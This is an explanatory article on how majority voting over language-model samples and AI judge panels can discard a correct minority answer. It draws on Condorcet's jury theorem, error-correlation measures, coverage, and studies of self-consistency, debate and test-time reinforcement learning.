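# When majority voting over AI answers and judges discards a correct minority

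## How AI answers are pooled by voting

Majority voting selects one answer from several that AI models have given to the same question. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its output piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Models from different companies also disagree with one another. Developers and researchers therefore often collect several answers to a question and keep the most common one. That answer does not need more than half of the votes. If five answers split two, one, one and one, the answer with two votes wins. This is strictly a plurality, but the AI literature calls it a majority vote.

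Majority voting needs no extra training and usually raises accuracy, but it sometimes discards a correct answer that was among those collected. To understand how, we need to know who votes, what each voter sees, and which part of each output is counted.

### Sampling one model many times

The simplest version uses a single model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named it self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The usual practice was to generate one chain of reasoning by taking the most likely continuation at every step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains for each question, with some randomness. All 40 come from the same model and prompt, and each is generated without access to the others.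 A parser then extracts the final answer from each chain (in arithmetic, the first number after "The answer is"), and the reasoning is not used again.

Majority voting assumes that wrong solutions to a problem seldom reach the same number, while different correct solutions all do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to its own output, and got 74.1%, no better than plain counting. The model gave its right and wrong solutions about equal probabilities, so the weights did little to tell them apart. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a letter. To tally essays, someone must first decide what makes two of them the same.

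### Panels of judges

In a judge panel, the models grade somebody else's answer to a question, usually because human graders would be too slow or too expensive. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, built a panel from three small models of different families: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. For factual questions, each judge received the question, a reference answer and the answer being tested, and marked the tested answer correct or incorrect without seeing the other verdicts. The majority decided. For a second task, graded from 1 to 5, the team averaged the scores because three judges often produced no clear majority.

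The panel was partly motivated by a single judge's tendency to favour its own writing. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4, a much larger model, scored 0.627 as sole judge and cost seven to eight times as much. Its score rose to 0.725 when its prompt included an instruction not to overthink. Haiku, one of the panel's members, scored 0.749 alone on the same questions and slightly beat the panel on another of the three datasets.

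Researchers have since used panels of AI judges on work that is harder to check. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models on 300 patient records. Three judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic independently scored every output on four criteria, including diagnosis and patient safety, and wrote out reasons for their scores. This produced more than 10,000 evaluations, more than the expert doctors could cover. The final score was the mean of the three judges' scores and left out their written reasons.

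Panels can require unanimity instead of a majority. The panels in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which check AI-written database queries, accept a query only when every judge agrees. Under this rule a lone objector can never be outvoted, but a single mistaken judge can cause a good query to be rejected.

### Voting after a debate

Some systems have models debate before they vote. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of a ChatGPT model answer a question separately. They then showed each copy the other copies' full responses and asked it for an updated answer, mostly for two rounds. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, one copy alone was right 67.0% of the time, a vote without debate 69.0%, and debate 81.8%. The copies usually converged on one answer. When copies don't converge, the standard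 protocol, as described in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), is to take a majority vote on the answers from the last round. This vote leaves out the first answers, the arguments, and the record of which copies changed their answers and why.

Choi and colleagues treated a plain majority vote as a debate with zero rounds, which lets them measure how much discussion adds. Across seven benchmarks, voting on the first answers from five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 76.9% on average, while the best of their debate variants scored 73.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the large gain that Du and colleagues had found from debate, and it suggests that voting produced much of the improvement that had been credited to discussion.

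A system can put a question to several models and show the user their answers without taking a vote. Model Council, an early-access feature of the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, sends one question to a GPT model and a Claude model at the same time. According to Microsoft (2026), the user gets both full reports and a summary, written by a separate judge model, of where they agree, where they diverge, and what only one of them contributed. A majority vote could not settle a disagreement between two models anyway, but with this design a fact that only one model found still reaches the user, who has to decide what it is worth.

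### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published his jury theorem. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) concerns a choice between two alternatives, one of them correct, and assumes independence and competence. Independence means that whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. Competence means that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. If both assumptions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

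Suppose each voter is independently right 60% of the time. With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With nine voters the figure is 73.3%, and with 101 it is about 98%. This follows from the law of large numbers, since the share of correct votes settles near 60%, a majority, as votes accumulate. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters lowers accuracy, and the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three voters and 26.7% with nine.

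When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote even if its probability is far below one half. Choi and colleagues proved that, given enough votes from independent voters, it only has to be the single most likely answer. The smaller its lead over the runner-up, the more votes are needed. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%, because the wrong answers were split among different alternatives.

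Both premises are doubtful for language models. Voters who never see each other's votes can still make the same mistakes, since they may share evidence or ways of thinking. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. And a voter that is right 60% of the time on average may have well under a 50% chance of being right on a particular question.

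### A correct minority and minority evidence

A correct minority is a group of voters who give the right answer and lose the vote. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Minority Truth" and measures how common it is. Three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds, the models were split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, about a quarter. On the other 511, siding with the dissenter would have gained nothing or done harm, so routinely trusting the minority would be worse than following the majority. Some researchers now score the two kinds of question separately, as in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), because a method can look good overall while failing nearly every time the majority is wrong.

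Minority evidence is a fact, counterexample or argument that few voters hold. For example, five reviewers might vote on whether a program is safe to release. Four read the code and see nothing wrong, but the fifth finds an input that crashes it. The tally is 4 to 1 for release and doesn't include the input, although anyone could have settled the matter in seconds by running the program on it. The fifth reviewer is a correct minority and also holds minority evidence, but one can exist without the other. If the other four persuade the fifth to vote for release, the vote is 5 to 0 and there is no longer a correct minority, but the input still crashes the program. A reviewer who votes against release on a hunch and happens to be right is a correct minority without evidence.

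The first public version of Bugbot, a code reviewer from the AI programming tool maker Cursor, used a similar method. According to the company's account, quoted in a user's post on Cursor's forum, *Bug bot efficiency*, the tool read each proposed change eight times, with the parts of the change in a different random order each time. It then used majority voting to remove any bug that only one pass had found. This filter made sense because models often report bugs that do not exist. However, it could not distinguish a false alarm from a real bug that was hard to spot, and the vote count alone could not determine how much weight to give one report when the other seven passes had not found the bug. Cursor later dropped the fixed sequence of steps. A forum summary of the company's post, *Building a better Bugbot*, describes a system that follows up anything suspicious and uses tools to check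 it.

### Coverage and the limit on recovery

Coverage is the usual measure of how much a better rule than counting votes could recover. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) defined it in *Large Language Monkeys* as the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is right. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.1, that is 65% after ten tries and 99.5% after fifty. The chance has to be calculated separately for each problem. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Two tries then cover half of the problems, but using the average p of one half in the formula would give three quarters.

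Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B, a small model, on a sample of competition mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Accuracy improved much less when the final answer was chosen by voting or by a second model trained to score answers, and the biggest gain over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick also found a large gap between coverage and voting accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B reached 100% coverage, while majority voting levelled off at 87% accuracy. On the 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-1B reached 88% coverage and 45% accuracy with voting.

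A system can turn coverage into correct final answers only if something can recognise a right answer. Software tests and proof checkers can often do this. On a benchmark of real software faults, Brown and colleagues raised the share that a model fixed from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, using tests to pick out the attempts that worked. Without such a check, a system has to choose among answers it cannot verify.

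Any rule that chooses among existing answers can therefore improve on voting by at most the gap between coverage and voting accuracy. In the debates that He and colleagues ran, the vote was right on 74.3% of questions and a perfect chooser would have been right on 84.3%, so such a rule could add at most ten percentage points. When every answer is wrong, the system needs a new one, which further discussion occasionally produces. Du and colleagues saw debates reach the right answer after every copy had started out wrong.

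Chance alone can also raise the ceiling. Sixteen blind guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 99% of the time, and any split in a yes-or-no vote includes the correct verdict. In such cases, a large gap between the ceiling and the majority vote's accuracy is a poor measure of how much knowledge the vote discarded.

### How the count goes wrong

Some questions are misleading, so the most likely answer is wrong and adding votes makes it more certain to win. Models that learned from much of the same text can make the same mistake, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right. Some votes are also backed by stronger evidence than others, as in the example of the reviewer with the crashing input. Sometimes the facts that point to the right answer are spread among the voters, and no one has enough of them to vote correctly. If voters talk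 before voting, those who started with the right answer may give it up to match the rest, so their dissent never appears in the count.

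## When a model's most common answer is wrong

When one model answers the same question many times, it has a fixed probability of producing each possible answer. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of those probabilities but doesn't change them. With enough samples, the vote returns the model's most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, worked out how quickly this happens. Let p₁ be the probability of the right answer, pₖ the probability of a particular wrong answer, and N the number of independent samples. If the right answer is more likely than every wrong one, the chance that the vote picks it is at least

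1 − Σ e^(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. If some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote picks the right answer is at most

e^(−N(√pₖ − √p₁)²).

As N grows, the first bound approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. If the model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the squared difference of the square roots is about 0.025. The right answer therefore wins at most 36% of the time with 40 samples and at most 0.6% of the time with 200. About twelve of the 40 samples would be right, but the vote would usually discard them.

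*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a vote on two-option questions into two parts. The first is sampling error, the chance that the majority in a small sample differs from the majority that unlimited samples would give. It shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. The second is the chance that the unlimited majority is itself wrong, which more samples cannot reduce. When that majority is wrong, the vote can be right only through sampling error, so a small sample is more likely than a large one to give the correct answer.

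### Competence differs from question to question

Suppose a model answers a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each sampled answer is right with probability 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half. Nothing in a question shows which half it belongs to.

| Votes | Accuracy where competence is 0.8 | Accuracy where competence is 0.4 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
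| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

A single sample is right 60% of the time. If nine such samples were independent, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, their majority vote would be right 73.3% of the time. The model's majority vote is right only 62.3% of the time, and adding more votes lowers its accuracy. The theorem doesn't apply here because the samples are independent only for a given question, and their errors are correlated across the whole list. If the first sample is wrong, there is a 75% chance that the question came from the harder half, and the chance that a second sample is also wrong rises from 40% to 50%.

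Real models show much stronger dependence between errors. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, poses each question with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. For a Gemini model, the ratio was 10.7. The ratio is 1.5 in the example above and would be 1 if errors were independent. *MortarBench* attributes the pattern to stable false beliefs, but the ratio alone cannot establish that, because errors also recur on hard questions, even when the wrong answers differ.

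Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann conclude in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we are almost never justified in assuming both that jurors err independently and that each is right more often than not. Jurors' errors correlate because they share evidence and surroundings. If we hold those circumstances fixed, one juror's mistake no longer makes another's more likely. But some circumstances are misleading, such as a trial in which a witness seems honest and is lying, and there each juror may do worse than a coin toss. If we hold little fixed, it is plausible that jurors are right more often than not, but their errors correlate. Fixing more of the circumstances makes independence more plausible but competence less so.

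Repeated samples from a model are exactly independent when the question, prompt and weights are fixed, but this doesn't guarantee that each sample is likely to be correct.

Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a theorem with a weaker premise, which they call a tendency to competence. Voters may be worse than chance in some circumstances, as long as each competence above 0.5 is at least as common as the one equally far below it. For example, 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4. Accuracy then still rises with the number of votes, but towards a limit below certainty. That limit is the share of circumstances in which voters beat chance, plus half the share in which they exactly match it. The model in the table does not meet even this premise, because a competence of 0.4 occurs half of the time and 0.6 never does. Its accuracy therefore peaks at five votes and then falls.

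### Most questions can get worse while the average improves

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level, four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the expected accuracy of a full vote with that of a single sample on each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions, registered it, and confirmed it on the other 151. Voting still raised average accuracy over all 198 questions, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

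Both results can hold because the typical loss on a question is smaller than the typical gain. When a wrong answer is the most common, voting pushes the chance of a right answer towards zero, but that chance was already low. Voting pushes it towards one when the right answer is the most common. Suppose a wrong answer is the most common on six questions out of ten, and a single sample is right 20% of the time on each. On the other four, the right answer is the most common, and a single sample is right 50% of the time. With many votes, accuracy falls by 20 points on each of the six questions and rises by 50 points on each of the four. Voting has harmed 60% of the questions but raised average accuracy from 32% to 40%. In Bahuguna's data, the worst losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

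The same arithmetic limits what the 56.6% means, because a question counts as harmed even if voting only lowered the chance of a correct answer from one in fifty to zero. When a wrong answer is the most common one, a single sample is also more likely to be wrong than right, so using one sample instead of a vote would rescue few of these questions. Llama also barely beats the 25% expected from random guessing.

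A system that knew how many votes to take on each question could do much better. Using the answer key to pick the best number for every question would bring Qwen to 48.6% and Llama to 44.0%, although a few of those points come from choosing the number and scoring it on the same samples. Bahuguna looked for a signal that takes little compute and could help choose the number without the key.

### Agreement, entropy and the answer token

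Bahuguna tested whether agreement among a model's samples could show when to accept its most common answer. The rule drew eight samples, accepted their leading answer if at least three quarters of them gave it, and otherwise took the full vote of 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen, against 36.9% for always taking the full vote, and none of the 22 settings tried did meaningfully better. On questions where at least three quarters of a model's samples agreed, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. Llama did slightly better, at 30.4%, on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna has no explanation for this and calls it an open problem. The rule's design does explain part of why it scored about the same as the full vote. When eight samples mostly agree, a vote of 64 will nearly always return the same answer, so accepting it early saves computing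 time but changes few outcomes.

Token entropy failed because it was measuring how predictable the prose was. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, the pieces of text that it writes one at a time. Bahuguna averaged it over each whole response. Qwen's responses ran to about 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer. Leaving out the answer token, whose own entropy was 0.0536, changed the average only from 0.2232 to 0.2237.

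Bahuguna then measured confidence at the answer token itself, as the gap in log-probability between the model's chosen letter and the next most likely letter. Confidence was extremely high in nearly every sample. Even among samples that disagreed with the leading answer, the median gap corresponded to odds of about 780 million to one. The reasoning seems to have settled the answer before the model writes the letter. Across different questions, a large gap was somewhat more common among right samples (82.0%) than wrong ones (76.2%). But Bahuguna found no difference between right and wrong samples of the same question, which are the samples that a vote compares.

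This result covers one model and does not rule out every signal. Bahuguna notes that in earlier work on a method called Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, some measures of confidence did separate right from wrong samples within a question. Bahuguna also cites Iwase and colleagues, who cut off chains of reasoning partway and had the model finish them again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, right chains led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones did. This test uses the reasoning, which the answer token does not reflect.

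### Reasoning makes errors rarer and more alike

Newer models usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) examined how this affects voting. The study used 74,944 samples, with eight models each answering 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times. Its main comparison tested each of two sizes of Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, so the weights and training were the same in both conditions.

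Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, coincide. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

With six wrong samples, C is 0 if all six differ and 1 if all six match. If four give one answer and two give another, C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. Switching reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons. For the larger Qwen3 on competition mathematics, C rose from 0.297 to 0.487. C also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems on which both modes made errors, so the increase was not just a by-product of the reasoning mode failing on different problems.

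Voting should help less when errors are concentrated, because a correct minority can win a plurality only if the wrong answers are scattered. But reasoning also made errors much rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. These two effects roughly cancelled. On the mathematics benchmark, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether reasoning was on or off. Among problems where only a minority of samples were right, the vote still found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. That difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

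Althoubi also tested whether giving confident samples more weight could recover correct minorities. Across 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks, weighting never beat the plain vote by a statistically significant margin. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In the other 1.5% of cases, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found much the same in the original self-consistency experiments. In the smaller Qwen3, a high probability on the answer token was associated with right answers when reasoning was off but with wrong ones when it was on. Althoubi tested only weighting, so a method that discards low-confidence samples before counting might do better.

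Althoubi presents concentrated errors as the missing explanation for why Bahuguna's agreement rule failed. They can explain at most part of the failure, because agreement was misleading in Bahuguna's study even though neither model was trained as a reasoning model.

### Results on stronger models

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) took five samples per question on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Voting raised GPT-5 from 97.3% to 99.0%, Claude Opus 4 from 97.1% to 98.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.6% to 98.6%. All five samples matched on more than 90% of the questions. Ku calls the gains negligible and the models' errors deterministic. But voting corrected 18 of the 28 errors in GPT-5's first samples and introduced none. "Deterministic" does fit the remaining ten errors, because sampling GPT-5 again would probably have produced the same wrong letter.

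A harder test is to change the wording of the question between samples. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, did this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, many from professional exams. They reordered the options, paraphrased the question, translated it or added irrelevant text, and measured how consistent the answers were. Of 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, a common threshold for trusting an answer. In 77.7% of those cases, every version of the question produced the same wrong answer. Keeping only the consistent answers cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors passed this filter, and further sampling would mostly repeat them.

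High agreement can mislead more on questions that are harder for the model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, when at least 80% of the full-size model's samples agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7, with ten samples on each of 48 questions, gave 36%. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, so the true rates could be lower.

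Ding also found that part of the agreement came from the position of the options. GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy on 48 questions fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered. A bias towards certain letters affects every sample the same way while the order stays fixed, so voting cannot average it out. Ku also shuffled the options and found no such effect in any of the models on the law school test.

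Correct answers can be rare when models attempt research mathematics. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 questions from mathematicians and had three models attempt each one 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, but it solved 19 of those in at most three of its 20 attempts, and only 15% of all its attempts were correct. GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once, and 52% of its attempts were correct. The study did not use majority voting, but in a vote, three correct answers would lose to any wrong answer that four attempts shared.

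Most of these questions are easy for newer models. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of them in a single run with web search and code execution. Four questions went unsolved in that round, although weaker models had solved two of them in the earlier round of 20 attempts.

### Training a model on its own majority

Some developers also use the majority's answer to train the model. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model trains on questions without an answer key. The training program samples, say, 32 solutions to a question, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every solution that reached it. This makes the model more likely to give that answer. The method often improves accuracy. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition problems from 46.1% to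 56.1%.

When the majority is wrong, the same procedure trains the model to repeat the error. Shen and colleagues give an example with 32 solutions: 18 share a wrong answer, ten are right and four are wrong in other ways. The 18 receive the reward. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each solution's reward with the group average, so it makes the popular wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The wrong answer then starts the next round with a larger share of the votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how repeated rounds can leave the model settled on the wrong answer, and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

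Majority training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of competition problems from 12.4% to 49.5%, but at least one of 32 samples was right on only 50.0% of the problems. The model was right in nearly every sample on half of the problems and in none on the rest, so there was hardly a correct minority left for a better selection rule to find. When Shen and colleagues trained the same model with the true answers, its accuracy reached 88.2%, and at least one sample was right on 95.0% of the problems.

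A developer who checks only how often rewards are accurate can miss that wrong answers are being rewarded. Suppose a wrong answer wins with six votes out of 32, four solutions are right, and the other 22 give different wrong answers. Those 22 correctly receive no reward, so 69% of the rewards are accurate even though every rewarded solution is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". In one of Shen and colleagues' training runs, reward accuracy was 94.7% at the start and 94.2% at the end, when 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

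One precaution is to withhold the reward when the vote is close. GRPO gives a larger push to each rewarded solution when few solutions earn the reward, so a narrow plurality has an outsized effect. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards an answer only if it leads clearly. This guards against scattered votes but not against a wrong answer that wins decisively. Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training without outside supervision cannot in general distinguish a decisive wrong majority from a decisive right one.

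*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) links sampled solutions that share an answer, reason in similar ways and have high confidence, then rewards the most cohesive group, which need not be the largest. The paper derives a threshold at which a correct minority can beat a larger wrong group. However, this information all comes from the model, and a wrong majority whose members reason alike would also be cohesive.

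Shen and colleagues instead added outside information by training a second model, the checker, on a limited set of questions with known answers. This training gave extra weight to wrong majorities and correct minorities. While the main model trains, the checker examines the most common answer, then the runner-up if it rejects the first. If it rejects both, no solution earns a reward. This method gave higher final accuracy than plain majority rewards in all nine setups tested. For Llama-3.1-8B on the competition problems, it raised reward accuracy from 61.5% to 89.5% and coverage after training from 50% to 75%, even though the checker was trained on a different set of problems. However, the checker withheld more rewards from right answers than the plain vote did, and on some questions it kept abstaining while the main model stayed wrong.

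## When different models make the same mistakes

Taking more samples from one model cannot correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Polling several different models helps only to the extent that they fail on different questions. If most of them give the same wrong answer to a question, that answer wins the vote over any correct one.

### What error correlation measures

Error correlation is the degree to which two voters are wrong on the same items, beyond what their separate error rates predict. To calculate it, write down a 1 for each item that a voter gets wrong and a 0 for each that it gets right, and take the ordinary correlation coefficient r between two voters' lists. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to split the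 share of items on which both voters are wrong into two parts:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance. Two judges who are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% of them if their errors were independent. With r = 0.391, they are both wrong on 17%.

Two judges can agree often even when their errors are uncorrelated. If they judge independently and are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, they will agree on 82% of them, almost always because both are right.

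Two models that are both wrong on a question can also give different wrong answers, unless the only options are yes and no. This happens often when many answers are possible, and a correct minority can then win the vote because the wrong votes are split.

Some questions are hard for every model, so a high correlation between models' errors does not prove that they share a false belief. The same is true of one model's repeated errors. A high correlation also does not mean that one model influenced another, which is a separate cause that arises only when voters can read one another's answers.

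### The effective number of votes

Correlated votes carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If each vote has variance v and each pair of votes has correlation r, the average of k votes has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. For a panel, r is the mean error correlation over all pairs of judges. Nine judges with r = 0.391 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Five are worth 1.95, so the last four add less than a quarter of a vote. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, so adding more of these judges can't raise the total above about 2.6 independent votes.

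### Nine judges from seven companies

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Its panel consisted of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

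The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, the study measured how often each judge gave each label, depending on the correct label and on how much the people had disagreed. A simulation drew the nine votes independently from those frequencies, 10,000 times for each pair. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. But the study measured difficulty by human disagreement, which is only a rough guide to how hard an item is for a language model.

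All nine judges gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was right 90.9% of the time, or wrong about once in eleven. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases.

The majority was wrong on 280 pairs. No judge was right on 51 of them, so on the other 229 the majority outvoted at least one judge who had the correct label. Some of those judges were probably right by luck, since there were only three labels to choose from.

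The study repeated the test on three more sets of 1,000 items. SNLI is another set of sentence pairs. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and in RewardBench, it is to choose the better of two chatbot replies.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
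| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on the main test and beat it on the other three. But finding the best judge requires an answer key, and it was not always the same model. Qwen3-32B led on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on RewardBench. A judge picked at random would have been right on 67.5% of the MNLI pairs on average, which is worse than the panel.

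In the study, reweighting the votes closed little of the gap to the simulated panel. Neither Dawid-Skene estimation, which infers each judge's error rates from the votes alone, nor weighting judges by their measured accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the plain vote on AlphaNLI.

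The study's SNLI results do not quite support its conclusion that the problem lies in the votes and that no weighting can fix it. Giving all the weight to the best judge on SNLI would have closed 6.5 points of the 14-point gap, so better weights existed, although the methods tested did not find them.

### Human labels as the standard

In the three sentence datasets, the correct label was decided by a vote among people, and the samples deliberately include disputed items. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs. Of the 51 pairs on which every judge was marked wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third of the sample. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the label counted as correct. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings that most models prefer.

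This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where people mostly agreed. It was lowest on RewardBench, whose correct answers do not come from a poll of 100 people.

Human annotators make correlated errors too. The study sampled ten human labels for each item and found that they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, a mean error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The models' correlation on the same datasets was 0.33 to 0.39. However, the comparison favours the humans because their majority defines the correct label, so a mistake that most of them share never counts as an error.

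Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness made little difference, leaving the panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. When the judges wrote out their reasoning first, the number fell to 1.94 and accuracy fell to 69.2%. Althoubi had similarly found that a single model's wrong answers became more alike when it reasoned.

### Surveys of shared errors

Larger surveys show that the nine judges are not unusual. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more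 errors than others. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly stated link.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would pick the same wrong answer more often than it predicts. Mistakes in the answer key could also increase the measured agreement on wrong answers, because accurate models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. Tempting options lead a majority vote to the wrong answer just as shared training does, but a faulty key only makes the vote look less accurate than it is.

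Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy. It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on 81.3% of them. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 88%, they score 0.36. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

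Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, but it was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty is probably not the main reason for the rise.

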